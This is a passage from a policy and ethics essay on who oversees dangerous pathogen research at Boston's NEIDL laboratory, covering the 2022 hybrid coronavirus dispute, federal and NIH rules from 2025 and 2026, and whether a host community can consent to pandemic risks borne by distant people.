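A less flattering explanation is that competitions favor places that need the money. The NIH expected the new building in Hamilton to bring 100 jobs and an annual payroll of $6.6 million, a lot for a town that size. Yuba County, one of the places near Davis that offered to take the rejected laboratory, is considerably poorer than Davis, a prosperous university city.

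Economic need alone can't explain which communities host these laboratories. According to KFF Health News, about one in eight people in Hamilton live below the federal poverty line, which is close to the national rate. Hamilton, Galveston and Manhattan, Kansas, also already had related laboratories. The bidders were usually universities and state agencies, which could gain much more from a laboratory than the people living next to it.

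Jobs can still make it harder for a town to object once a laboratory is there. When a federal commission proposed closing the Hamilton campus in 1983, local officials and residents fought to save it and its 130 jobs. But some residents opposed the BSL-4 building 20 years later. A few of them told Tucknott that they expected it to help the economy but thought the danger outweighed the benefit.

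## Who decides which experiments are done once a laboratory is open?

The NIH's 2012 study of the Boston laboratory covered 13 pathogens. In March 2020, a little over two years after the laboratory received its last permit for BSL-4 work, its scientists gave the city a plan for research on the virus that causes COVID-19. The virus is airborne, and nobody could have assessed it in the 2012 study or when choosing the site because it had not yet appeared.

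Scientists can also alter the pathogens they already have, for example to weaken a virus for a vaccine or to learn what makes it dangerous. A modest change in how well a virus spreads could matter more than the laboratory's location. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, moving an outbreak from the city to a suburb lowered its chance of becoming sustained by 11 percentage points. An experiment that increased the average number of people each patient infects from 1 to 1.5 would raise that chance by 58 percentage points.

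A building permit reveals little about which pathogens a laboratory will handle over time, since the same BSL-3 room can hold tuberculosis bacteria one year and 1918 influenza the next. Each experiment therefore needs its own review. In Boston, that is the job of a university committee, the city's health commission and, for some projects, the federal government.

### Cambridge's citizen board

The best-known American case of a city judging experiments took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to convert part of a biology building there for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Harvard planned a laboratory at the third of four containment levels, on a scale much like today's biosafety levels. Some scientists, including some on Harvard's faculty, feared that the new technique could produce bacteria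 that caused disease in unpredictable ways.

Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime critic of Harvard, held public hearings that June and July. The first was on June 23, the day the NIH released its original safety guidelines for the research. Scientists testified on both sides. The city council then asked for a three-month pause in the riskier experiments and later extended the pause.

The city manager appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nun who was also a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a philosopher of science. None of them worked with recombinant DNA. After months of testimony, they unanimously recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council passed an ordinance the next month. It made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in Cambridge who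 used recombinant DNA, and it created a permanent city committee to oversee the work.

The NIH could not have done this itself, because it enforced its guidelines as a condition of its grants, and a company that took no NIH money could ignore them. A city can regulate research within its borders regardless of who funds it.

Cambridge is good evidence that residents with no background in a field can review its experiments without simply banning them. The rules did not drive scientists away, since the city later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. Cambridge is much weaker evidence that such a board makes research safer. Most of the early fears about recombinant DNA proved exaggerated, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years, so the extra safeguards were never tested much. The board also had no members from Boston or anywhere else outside Cambridge,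 although escaped bacteria could have spread there.

### Boston's permits and project reviews

Boston now has a permanent system for overseeing laboratories. According to the Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Safety*, a laboratory in the city needs an annual permit to operate at BSL-3 or above, or to use recombinant DNA at BSL-2 or above. The commission also inspects laboratories. In slides from a November meeting, the commission (2018) listed the goals of local oversight, which included making sure that every laboratory reports infectious diseases to the city and applying "heightened review" to BSL-4 research. Boston University had been slow to report its tularemia cases.

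According to a meeting summary from the Boston Public Health Commission, the NEIDL's permit for BSL-4 work came with extra conditions. The university had to satisfy the commission that it could isolate an exposed worker, and had to document staff training. It must also notify the city council and the head of the commission at least 30 days before starting any new BSL-4 project. The commission's regulations prohibit some kinds of research.

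Councilors receive the 30-day notice but have no vote on the project. To stop it, they would have to persuade the commission or pass an ordinance. In 2014 the council took several weeks just to go from its hearing on a BSL-4 ban to the vote, so it would have to move unusually fast to block an experiment before it began.

The commission reviews research protocols (the written plans for a project) as well as buildings, and it can refuse approval. Its advisory body, the Boston Biosafety Committee, can only make recommendations.

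The university's Community Liaison Committee has even less influence. Residents who join it hear about the laboratory's work, pass on neighbors' concerns and advise the university, but they cannot stop an experiment that the university and the city have approved.

Neighbors have more formal power on the university's institutional biosafety committee, which reviews experiments with biological hazards. Boston University's *Appendix O* summarizes the city's rules for these committees. At least two members must come from the community and have no connection to the institution. Each year, the committee must hold a public meeting and send the city a report on its minutes and membership.

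### The hybrid coronavirus of 2022

In October 2022, researchers at the NEIDL posted a paper about a hybrid virus that combined parts of the original COVID-19 virus and its Omicron variant. They wanted to understand why Omicron usually caused milder disease. The Daily Mail, a British newspaper, highlighted the finding that the hybrid had killed 80 percent of infected mice. Boston University called the story "false and inaccurate" in *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), published on its research news site, The Brink.

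#### Was the hybrid more dangerous?

The two sides compared the hybrid with different viruses. CBS News' *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review* reported that the original virus had killed all the infected mice and Omicron had killed none. The university used the original as its baseline and said it had made that virus less dangerous. It denied that the work was "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities.

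Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron, the variant then circulating, and concluded that the virus had become deadlier. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called the experiments "unquestionably" gain-of-function research, but said the term covers many harmless experiments and some that could be dangerous.

Lipsitch was probably right about the term, but whether it applies does not determine how dangerous the work was. The original virus killed every mouse but only a small percentage of the people it infected, so the 80 percent death rate in mice does not predict the rate in people. Mouse deaths are also a poor measure of how well a virus would spread between people, which matters most for a pandemic. Other scientists had done similar work without controversy. Researchers at the Food and Drug Administration had made such hybrids that summer, and the agency's internal reviewers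 had decided the work did not need special federal review.

#### Who had approved it?

Boston University said its institutional biosafety committee, made up of scientists and local community members, had reviewed and approved the COVID-19 research, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research*. The Boston Public Health Commission had also approved it. A spokesperson told CBS News that the scientists had submitted their protocol in March 2020.

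Scientists did not identify Omicron until November 2021, so the plan of March 2020 cannot have mentioned it. Unless the researchers later sent the city amendments, the commission had agreed to a general line of coronavirus research and not to this particular hybrid. After the news broke, the commission rechecked the application to see whether the researchers had followed their protocol. Project-by-project review offers limited protection if a project can change this much under an old approval.

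The researchers worked at BSL-3, while much of the siting dispute had been about BSL-4. The ban that the city council rejected in 2014 would not have applied to this study, and the rule about giving the council 30 days' notice did not apply either.

#### Did the university have to tell the NIH?

At the time, federal experts were supposed to review experiments that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous before the government funded them. Offord reports in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the NIH institute that had paid for much of the NEIDL, had not known the work involved a hybrid virus. The university replied that it had no duty to disclose the work because it had paid for the study itself. The director of the research team agreed but conceded that the rules were "a murky world."

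The paper made matters worse by acknowledging five NIH grants. On October 20 the NIH asked the university to explain them. The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request* gives the answer from Gloria Waters, the university's vice president for research. She said the scientists were right to mention two of the grants, which had bought shared equipment, but should not have cited the other three, because the new study only drew on knowledge from earlier research they had supported.

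Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University biologist and frequent critic of such research, found it "concerning" that the NIH institute had not flagged the work as possibly needing review. The university's position was a reasonable reading of rules tied to funding. But the NIH had helped pay for the building, the equipment and the earlier research, and its right to review the experiment still depended on who had paid for the final step, even though the source of the money did not affect the chance of an escape.

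### The university committee's outside members

The hybrid went before a biosafety committee even though the university was paying for the work, because the NIH guidelines, which began in 1976, apply to institutions that receive NIH support. Those institutions must have a committee to review their work with recombinant DNA. The committee needs at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community.

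The institution chooses all the committee's members, including the outsiders. On a committee of five, the other three members can outvote the two community members, who would have even less weight on a larger committee. Most of the others usually work for the same institution as the scientists whose projects they judge. They know the rooms and the staff, which helps them spot practical problems, but their employer benefits when research goes ahead.

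The guidelines also have a large gap because they cover genetically engineered material but not natural pathogens. A project with unmodified Ebola virus can therefore fall outside them, although the select agent rules would still apply. An institution can choose to send all its hazardous work to the committee, and Boston's permit system covers all BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories.

### The federal limits on dangerous research

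On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to replace the government's 2024 policy on risky pathogen research within 120 days. The NIH then began to terminate or suspend funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research, and the Department of Agriculture issued its own guidance. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear which older rules applied in the meantime. The replacement policy came out in July 2026, nearly 11 months late.

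*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that seeks to make a pathogen more dangerous, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously damage society. It lists seven dangerous outcomes, including greater harm, easier spread and resistance to treatment. Damage to society includes uncontrolled epidemics and trade losses in farming, so the policy could rule out an experiment in Kansas that made foot-and-mouth disease worse.

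Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier federal rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. The new policy can therefore cover a new or hybrid virus that isn't on any list.

A project that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes can still get federal money, but it has to go through several steps:

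1. The lead scientist decides whether the project might meet the definition and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a panel at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work from crossing the line.
3. A single federal review body studies the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
4. The funding agency decides.

The public has no guaranteed place in any of these steps. The institution's panel needs at least five members with scientific expertise, but the policy only encourages institutions to add people from the local community. The federal body is to include experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics, but it has no seat for the public. It must publish an annual report on its recommendations that leaves out sensitive information.

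Much depends on the scientist's own answer in the first step. Funding agencies must check the answers, and the federal body may audit up to 25 percent of the negative ones each year. If it picks them at random, a wrong "no" has at least a 75 percent chance of avoiding an audit that year. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a deliberately false answer, but a penalty does little to prevent honest mistakes. The definitions leave plenty of room for such mistakes because they rely on phrases such as "substantial risk" without giving a numerical threshold. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion.

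The policy also does little to control research that the federal government doesn't fund. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must check all of its research against the definitions and report each year any risky projects funded by other sources. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to set up similar checks. According to the policy, Congress would have to act before the government could stop all such research.

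If Boston University repeated its 2022 study under these rules, it would have to tell its main federal funder, provided the hybrid counted as potentially dangerous. But with an annual report, the funder might learn of the experiment only after it was over, and would have no direct power to forbid it.

The government had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the expected date for the guidance. By early December 2026, the government had apparently announced neither. The suspension from the 2025 order continues until both are in place, so projects in the uncertain category cannot get federal money.

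### The NIH's draft biosafety policy

The NIH is separately rewriting its guidelines, which date from 1976. It published a draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) on August 19 and took comments until October 19. Its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) gave a target of fall 2026 for the final policy, but apparently none had appeared by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after publication, so they cannot apply before June 2027.

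The draft would cover natural pathogens that cause human disease as well as engineered ones. It would apply to all such research at any institution with NIH funding, even if NIH did not fund the project. It would not cover foot-and-mouth disease, because it deals only with risks to human health.

The draft would give the NIH a say it lacked in 2022 over some projects. An institution would need NIH approval before working with a novel pathogen that has no assigned risk group or recommended biosafety level, and the draft counts hybrids as "novel" organisms. If this rule had applied in 2022 and the NIH had decided that the Boston hybrid had no assigned level, the university would have needed approval even though it was spending its own money. However, the NIH would judge only whether the precautions were right, not whether the experiment was worth doing.

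#### Public members

Under the draft, committees would still need only two outside members, who must have a vote. The NIH would encourage institutions to open committee meetings to the public but would not require it.

One change in the draft guidelines could reduce what the outside members get to decide. According to a comparison table from the NIH (2026), the current guidelines do not let one member or a small group approve research on the committee's behalf. The draft would allow this for several kinds of lower-risk work, with the full committee told afterward. These include work with unmodified Risk Group 2 pathogens such as *Salmonella*, a common cause of laboratory infections. The current guidelines do not require any committee review of unmodified *Salmonella*, so even a single reviewer would be an improvement. The outside members would lose influence mainly over low-risk genetic engineering,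 which is unlikely to endanger their neighbors.

#### Disclosure

The public would gain more from the draft's disclosure rules. Institutions already have to post the minutes of committee meetings held since June 1, 2025, as the NIH (2026) explains in a draft template for the minutes. They do not have to post reports of accidents, though people can get these through a freedom of information request. Under the draft, institutions would publish all their incident reports online, including those on incidents too minor to report to the NIH, and keep them there for at least five years. They could remove private or sensitive details.

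These rules might not have prevented Boston University's silence about tularemia. On October 28, 2004, the university had test results showing a contaminated strain. Under the draft it would have had to notify the NIH within a day, send a full report within 30 days, and publish the report within 30 days of the NIH's final response. Even if the NIH had responded immediately, the university could have waited until about December 27 to publish. The draft sets no deadline for the NIH, and a delay of a few weeks would have let the university publish after the zoning commission's vote in January.

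Publishing every accident could also make workers less willing to report them, and unreported needlesticks were the most serious weakness in the Boston risk estimates. To encourage reporting, the NIH proposes a national center that would collect confidential reports of near misses, and it promises not to use them for enforcement unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. This would help researchers learn from small failures, but workers who feared the consequences of reporting a needlestick would have the same reasons to hide it, because an injury with a possible exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4 would still require a report to the NIH, and eventually a public one.

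### Who could stop a project that might start a pandemic?

The table shows who could block a dangerous experiment at the NEIDL under the rules in force in December 2026.

| Body | Can it stop the project? | Does its power depend on who pays? | Whom does it represent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University biosafety committee | Yes | No, for recombinant work at an NIH-funded institution | The university, with at least two members for the community |
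| Boston Public Health Commission | Yes | No | People in Boston |
| Community Liaison Committee | No | Not applicable | Neighbors of the laboratory |
| Federal funding agencies | They can refuse to pay | Yes | The national public |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Yes, for listed pathogens | No | The national public |

If a project needs federal money, the funding agency is the strongest check. It can refuse funding before the work starts, and the 2026 policy requires it to consider epidemics and economic damage far from the laboratory. For a privately funded project, the only federal body with legal power over the experiment is the Select Agent Program, which must approve certain experiments on listed pathogens in advance. Its list includes the 1918 influenza virus but not the virus that causes COVID-19.

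Only the university's committee and the city's health commission could therefore have refused the 2022 study in advance, and both had approved the research. Most American cities have no permit system like Boston's, so the university's committee would have decided alone there.

Neither the city commission nor the federal agency has much reason to consider people far away. Boston has about one in 12,000 of the world's people, so if a pandemic harmed everyone equally, a commission that counted only Boston residents would leave out nearly all of the harm. It might still refuse a dangerous experiment, since a pandemic would be terrible for Boston too, but it could also reasonably accept a tiny risk to the city in return for jobs and medical research. A federal agency that counted only Americans would include about 4 percent of the harm. The 2026 policy refers to danger to Americans and urges other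 countries to end such research, but gives them no part in reviewing American projects.

Multiple reviews also add less protection than they appear to, because every reviewer starts from the same scientist's description of the experiment. The three researchers who caught tularemia in 2004 believed their strain was harmless, and they would have said so to the university, the city and the NIH.

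## Whose consent should count when a local laboratory can harm distant people?

Boston's laboratory needed permits from the city, and Kansas won its laboratory partly by showing that local leaders wanted it. Nobody asked people in other countries about either one, although a pandemic that began in Boston would reach most of them. The argument that local approval is not enough has three steps:

1. People whom a decision exposes to serious risk should have a say in it.
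2. A decision to work with a contagious pathogen can expose people far from the laboratory to serious risk.
3. The host community's consent is therefore not enough, because it leaves those people out.

Distant people face a serious risk from pandemic influenza, though not from anthrax, which doesn't spread between people. The claim that everyone at risk should have a say is harder to defend.

### Who should have a say?

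Political philosophers call a broad version of this claim the all-affected principle: everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It explains why a town shouldn't pipe its sewage into a river without asking the town downstream.

It is hard to decide who counts as affected, and so who should vote, because the answer can depend on the result of the vote. Suppose only Bostonians vote on whether to allow research on pandemic influenza. If they refuse, the research puts nobody in Lagos, Nigeria, at risk, so people there seem to have had no claim to a vote. If Bostonians approve, people in Lagos are at risk and should have had a vote.

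Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, avoided this circle by counting everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any question voters might take up. Almost everyone in the world should then have a vote on almost everything. Goodin accepted that this follows logically from the principle, but he also considered substitutes for a worldwide vote, such as compensating outsiders whom a decision harms.

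*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but argues that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of working out which group should make a given decision. It also questions why everyone should have an equal say if people earn their say by having interests at stake. According to *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, some supporters of the principle want everyone affected to have an equal chance to take part, while others want each person's influence to match their stake. Matching influence to stakes would give a neighbor of the Boston laboratory more say than a person in Lagos, but the roughly 8 billion people outside Boston would together still easily outvote the neighbors.

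A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote only to people who must obey the resulting law. Nobody in Lagos has to obey Boston's health regulations, so nobody there would get a vote. This keeps electorates manageable but lets a country put foreigners at risk without asking them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) made the best case they could for this view, still found serious difficulties with it, and suggested treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

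The all-affected principle is too broad to settle who gets a vote. It is much easier to accept a weaker version, in which officials may not ignore people their decision puts at serious risk, even if those people live abroad. In both American disputes, foreigners got less consideration than this.

### When may one person put another at risk?

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson considered the problem from the perspective of the person creating the risk. In conventional risk analysis, experts add up the expected benefits and harms, and a large enough gain for some people can justify any risk to others. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson objected to this with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only qualified repairman, who will have a 90 percent chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbors a 1 in 1,000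 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause fewer deaths on average, 0.9 compared with ten. Hansson thought a rational manager might still refuse, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person.

If everyone had a right not to be put at risk, any one person could forbid many ordinary activities. Driving a car slightly endangers everyone on the street, and heating a house with coal slightly harms everyone who breathes the smoke. Hansson warned that the result would be "a society of stalemates." Exempting risks below a minimum probability would avoid this, but he found no basis in traditional theories of rights for choosing that minimum.

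In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each also gets to drive.

A laboratory can pass this test for people who would receive the vaccines it helps to develop. It's much harder to justify to people who would share the danger of a pandemic but might wait years for a vaccine. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by the NIH, Selgelid (2016) thought Hansson's condition would be too strict without exceptions, because science as a whole benefits some people much more than others. He preferred a sliding scale on which a risk becomes more acceptable as the system becomes fairer. This seems right, though it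 leaves officials a lot of room to accept unfair arrangements.

### Rules borrowed from medical research

A scientist needs a volunteer's informed consent and an ethics committee's approval to infect that volunteer with influenza, but does not need the consent of the millions of people an experiment might accidentally infect. *All research that might result in a pandemic must undergo external review* points out that American rules on human research protect the people enrolled in a study but almost entirely leave out bystanders.

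Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015) argued in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research* that some protections for research volunteers should apply to everyone a gain-of-function experiment endangers. They took two requirements from the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for medical experiments that judges wrote after trying Nazi doctors. Under these, the research must produce results that benefit society and that no other method could provide, and its risk must be in proportion to its humanitarian benefit.

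The Nuremberg Code is best known for requiring the subject's voluntary consent, which scientists can't get from everyone a pandemic might reach. The two requirements that Evans and colleagues chose could protect people who can't be asked, but they could also rule out a lot of research. Lipsitch and Galvani had already argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) that experiments creating new pandemic viruses meet neither requirement, because safer research could provide similar benefits.

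*Bystanders and ethical review of research* argues against extending ethics review in this way. Ethics committees exist because researchers may be tempted to put a study's design ahead of its subjects' welfare, which has led to serious abuses. Researchers have no such motive to mistreat bystanders, who are not part of the design. Research also affects outsiders in too many ways for a committee to review them all. This is a good reason not to make hospital ethics committees study every trial's effect on the neighborhood, but a weak reason to ignore bystanders when an experiment's main danger is a pandemic. A specialized body could apply the two requirements instead.

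### Four objections

#### Each distant person's risk is tiny

According to Hansson, the most common proposals treat a risk of death as too small to worry about when it is below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The Boston laboratory may well meet both limits. The earlier illustration, which combined the NIH's estimates with invented assumptions about pandemics, gave an average of 50 to 5,000 deaths over 50 years. Spread over 8 billion people, even 5,000 deaths would be a risk of 1 in 1.6 million per person.

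Limits on each person's risk make much more sense for small groups, because officials could make almost any danger look acceptable by dividing it among enough people. If each person in a town of 10,000 faces a 1 in a million risk of death, most likely nobody will die, but if everyone in the world faces the same risk, the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

For some research, experts disagree about whether the individual risk is tiny. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, cited by Selgelid, estimated that a laboratory creating pandemic viruses has a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a pandemic, which would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people. At the top of both ranges, one such laboratory would give everyone alive about a 1 in 6,000 chance each year of dying in a pandemic it caused. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, started from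 the same accident data as one of their calculations. After allowing for his own laboratory's precautions, he estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years.

If a laboratory poses only a tiny risk to each person, that is a good reason to deny any one person a veto, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk to billions of people when deciding whether to approve the laboratory.

#### Distant people gain too

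Research that leads to a vaccine people everywhere can get comes close to meeting Hansson's condition. For some of the work in Boston, this is the strongest of the four objections. People in central and west Africa are much more likely to catch Ebola than people in Boston are, so a treatment would help them most, and an escape in Boston would be unlikely to reach them.

The objection is weaker for an experiment that makes influenza more contagious. The danger would be worldwide, but the bioethicist Alta Charo, whom Selgelid quotes, expected the benefits to go disproportionately to wealthier people and countries. There might also be few benefits. Critics doubted that companies would make or stockpile a vaccine against a pandemic strain before it appeared in nature, and the natural strain might differ from the laboratory one. A report published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued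 that more scientific knowledge can't, by itself, justify putting other people's lives at risk.

People keep their claim to a say in the decision even if the laboratory would benefit them. Similarly, a surgeon has to get a patient's consent before an operation that would clearly help them.

#### National governments already represent their citizens

Steel (2026), a bioethicist at the NIH, argues in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that researchers usually don't need a community's separate permission. Citizens of a democracy already decide what research to allow by electing the people who make the laws, Steel reasons, so researchers who obey those laws have the community's permission. Steel admits that real democracies represent some groups badly, but replies that the same is true when they collect taxes or regulate traffic, and that no government would have any authority if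 every such failure canceled it.

This is a strong reply to a Nebraska rancher who objects to the Kansas laboratory. The rancher votes for members of Congress, and Congress held back the construction money until DHS studied the danger. The reply is weaker where voters don't know about the research. The Center for Health Security (2023), a research group at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that Americans have not consented to the risks from enhanced pandemic pathogens and that most have never heard of them.

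The reply doesn't cover foreigners. A person in Lagos can't vote for members of Congress, and although the Nigerian government can complain to American officials, those officials don't have to act on the complaint.

Steel makes a comparison that could help here, between people whom no legitimate government represents and an unconscious patient with no family. Doctors may treat such a patient without permission if waiting would do harm and almost anyone would want the treatment. If the choice depends heavily on the patient's own values and can wait, they should try to wake the patient first. Steel thinks a study of roof coatings that cool homes in hot, poor places could go ahead on this basis, because hardly anyone wants to suffer from heat.

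The same comparison could apply to people abroad. A study of an Ebola treatment would probably pass, since few people would object to it. An experiment that made influenza spread more easily would not, because well-informed people disagree strongly about whether the knowledge is worth the danger.

#### Nobody can ask everyone

Steel points out that the people whom research might affect, taken literally, include nearly everyone alive and everyone who will live later. Giving each of them a veto would be incoherent. In Steel's example, driving slightly endangers pedestrians, while staying at home makes the floor slightly more likely to collapse on the neighbor below. If the pedestrians and the neighbor both had a veto, a person could do neither. Pathogen research raises the same problem, because doing it might start a pandemic and not doing it might leave people without a vaccine when a natural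 pandemic arrives.

Asking only the neighbors may still not be enough. One alternative is to hold researchers to a stricter standard because they can't ask distant people for consent. According to Steel, a report on proposed trials that would have infected volunteers with Zika virus concluded that researchers should reduce the danger to bystanders to near zero, because bystanders couldn't know about the risk, protect themselves or consent. Another alternative is to ask governments. Selgelid held that the acceptability of risky research depends partly on whether other countries accept it, and that the country doing the work should consult and negotiate with them.

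Other countries can have a role in reviewing dangerous research without a worldwide vote, as they already do for smallpox. Governments agreed to keep the remaining known stocks of the virus at two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and a WHO committee with members from many countries reviews proposals to work with it. This arrangement depends on the cooperation of the two countries that hold the virus, and it would be harder to copy for influenza, which laboratories all over the world study. It also leaves out people whose own governments don't represent them.

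### What neighbors can still claim

Neighbors face nearly the same pandemic risk as everyone else, since infected workers commute and their contacts may live anywhere. But neighbors have other claims that distant people don't.

The laboratory's neighbors are the ones in danger if a pathogen drifts out of the building. Escaped anthrax spores or an earthquake that damages the laboratory could harm people down the street and nobody in the next state. Even if nothing ever escapes, neighbors put up with years of construction, extra traffic and deliveries of infectious material.

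The town's firefighters, paramedics and nurses may also have to deal with an accident. They need to know which pathogens are in the laboratory, and they need training and equipment that a small town might not be able to afford.

Some neighborhoods also have a history that makes a new burden worse. For many people in Roxbury, the Boston laboratory came after decades of segregation and neglect. Even a perfectly safe laboratory could be unfair to them if officials chose the neighborhood because its residents had little political power.

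Together these are good reasons to give neighbors more say than other people over where a laboratory goes and how it operates, but they don't give neighbors the right to accept the risk of a pandemic for everyone else.

### A toy case

An example with invented numbers shows how a host community deciding alone can approve a project that is harmful overall or reject one that is beneficial overall. Benefits and harms are in the same unit, and each harm is already multiplied by its probability. The two projects in the example each have an expected harm of 600, of which only 6 falls on the host community.

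| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the host | 100 | 2 |
| Expected harm to the host | 6 | 6 |
| **Host's net result** | **+94** | **−4** |
| Benefit elsewhere | 400 | 900 |
| Expected harm elsewhere | 594 | 594 |
| **Net result elsewhere** | **−194** | **+306** |
| **Total** | **−100** | **+302** |

A host that considers only its own interests accepts Project A, which does more harm than good overall, and refuses Project B, which would do much more good than harm.

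Letting a national government decide would fix only one of these mistakes. Suppose the country has 4 percent of the world's people and bears 4 percent of the harm, or 24, including the host's 6. If all the benefits of Project A stay in the country, it gains a net 476 while foreigners lose 576. The government then approves the project, repeating the host's error on a larger scale.

Suppose 600 of Project B's 900 goes to the rest of the country and 300 goes abroad. The country gains 578, so its government overrules the host and the project goes ahead. This is the better result overall, but foreigners still lose 276. Hansson objected to conventional risk analysis because a positive total can hide a large group of people who lose.

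### Veto, consultation and compensation

"A say" can mean a veto, a right to be consulted or a right to compensation, and each suits different people.

A veto lets its holder stop the project, as the Boston City Council could have done by law in 2014, when it voted against banning BSL-4 work. A host's veto protects neighbors well, but in the toy case it blocks Project B and doesn't stop Project A. It does less damage when another town would take the laboratory, though it may then only move the danger. A veto for every person on earth would stop all research. A veto for every government might stop nearly as much, and a government could use it to win concessions in an unrelated dispute.

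Consultation requires officials to listen before they decide, and sometimes to reply. It can include far more people than a veto can, because no single objection ends the project. But officials can listen and then do what they had already planned. South End residents got public meetings and hundreds of pages of replies, but only after the NIH had committed the money. Consultation is much more useful if it happens before officials choose a site and if independent experts check the officials' replies.

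Compensation works reasonably well when the damage has a price and an obvious cause. For example, a government can pay ranchers for slaughtered cattle and could also cover some of their lost exports.

Goodin's idea of compensating outsiders instead of giving them a vote fails for a pandemic, the worst harm a laboratory can do. The dead can't receive compensation, and no university or insurer could pay for millions of deaths. Victims would also have to prove where the disease came from, and scientists still disagree about the sources of the 1977 influenza and COVID-19.

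Distant people would have to receive most of their compensation in advance. Selgelid argued that wealthy countries doing this research should reduce the danger to vulnerable people abroad, share the benefits widely, and pay for any harm. A country might, for instance, guarantee poorer countries a share of any vaccine or help them detect outbreaks. These measures would make the arrangement fairer even if no pathogen ever escaped.

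### Can a developer buy consent?

Planners have thought about unwanted facilities for decades, mostly landfills, incinerators and stores of radioactive waste. Laws and Susskind (1991), in *Changing perspectives on the facility siting process*, described the usual method as "decide-announce-defend", in which experts choose a site in private, announce it and then fight the residents in court. The NIH and Boston University did much the same. Large unwanted facilities can no longer be built this way in the United States, according to The Regulatory Review's *Howard Kunreuther and the Facility Siting Credo* (2024). The Boston laboratory did open, but its final permit came 14 years after the grant.

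The alternative was the Facility Siting Credo, a list of 13 guidelines from a national workshop held in 1989 and 1990. Under it, developers should look for communities that volunteer, and treat an expression of interest as an invitation to negotiate rather than a commitment. They should compensate the host community for any damage they can't prevent and add enough benefits to leave it better off than before. They must never offer money in exchange for lower safety standards, and the agreement should state the conditions under which the facility must close. No single neighborhood should have to take many such facilities.

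The economist Howard Kunreuther was one of the main advocates of this approach. His *Voluntary Siting of Noxious Facilities* (1995) describes the basic difficulty as the host's belief that it bears most of the costs and risks while other people get the benefits. Project B in the toy case has this problem, and payment solves it. If the people who benefit elsewhere pay the host 5, the host comes out ahead by 1 and they still gain 301.

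*Siting Noxious Facilities* (Kunreuther, Fitzgerald and Aarts, 1993) tested the guidelines by surveying people involved in 29 attempts to site waste facilities in the United States and Canada. It found that trust between the developer and the host mattered, and that attempts were most likely to succeed where residents thought the facility was needed and well designed. This is useful evidence about how to get a facility accepted, but a successful siting is not necessarily safe or fair, and none of these facilities could have started a pandemic.

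Paying neighbors to accept a facility tends to work for landfills and prisons, but much less well for facilities that people find frightening, such as nuclear waste repositories. Residents may see the money as a bribe, and may care more about independent inspections or the power to shut the place down. Massachusetts tried to settle such disputes with a law on hazardous waste. As the National Academies describe it, the developer and the host community had to negotiate safety measures and compensation, and an arbitrator stepped in if they couldn't agree. The host community had only limited grounds for refusing.

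#### Why the host can't sell other people's consent

A contagious pathogen reverses Kunreuther's problem. The host may receive a large share of the jobs and money, as Kansas hoped to, while people elsewhere bear nearly all the worst harm. In Project A, the host already wants the laboratory. If the developer, based elsewhere, pays the host another 50, the host's gain rises from 94 to 144 and everyone else's loss rises from 194 to 244. The payment makes the host more eager for the laboratory but leaves the total loss at 100.

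People can consent to give up only their own claims. A tenant can agree to let a landlord drill through the night in return for lower rent, but that agreement doesn't bind the family next door. Similarly, a town can accept money for its own traffic, danger and emergency costs, but it has no authority to accept the risk of influenza on behalf of people in Lagos, however much the developer pays.

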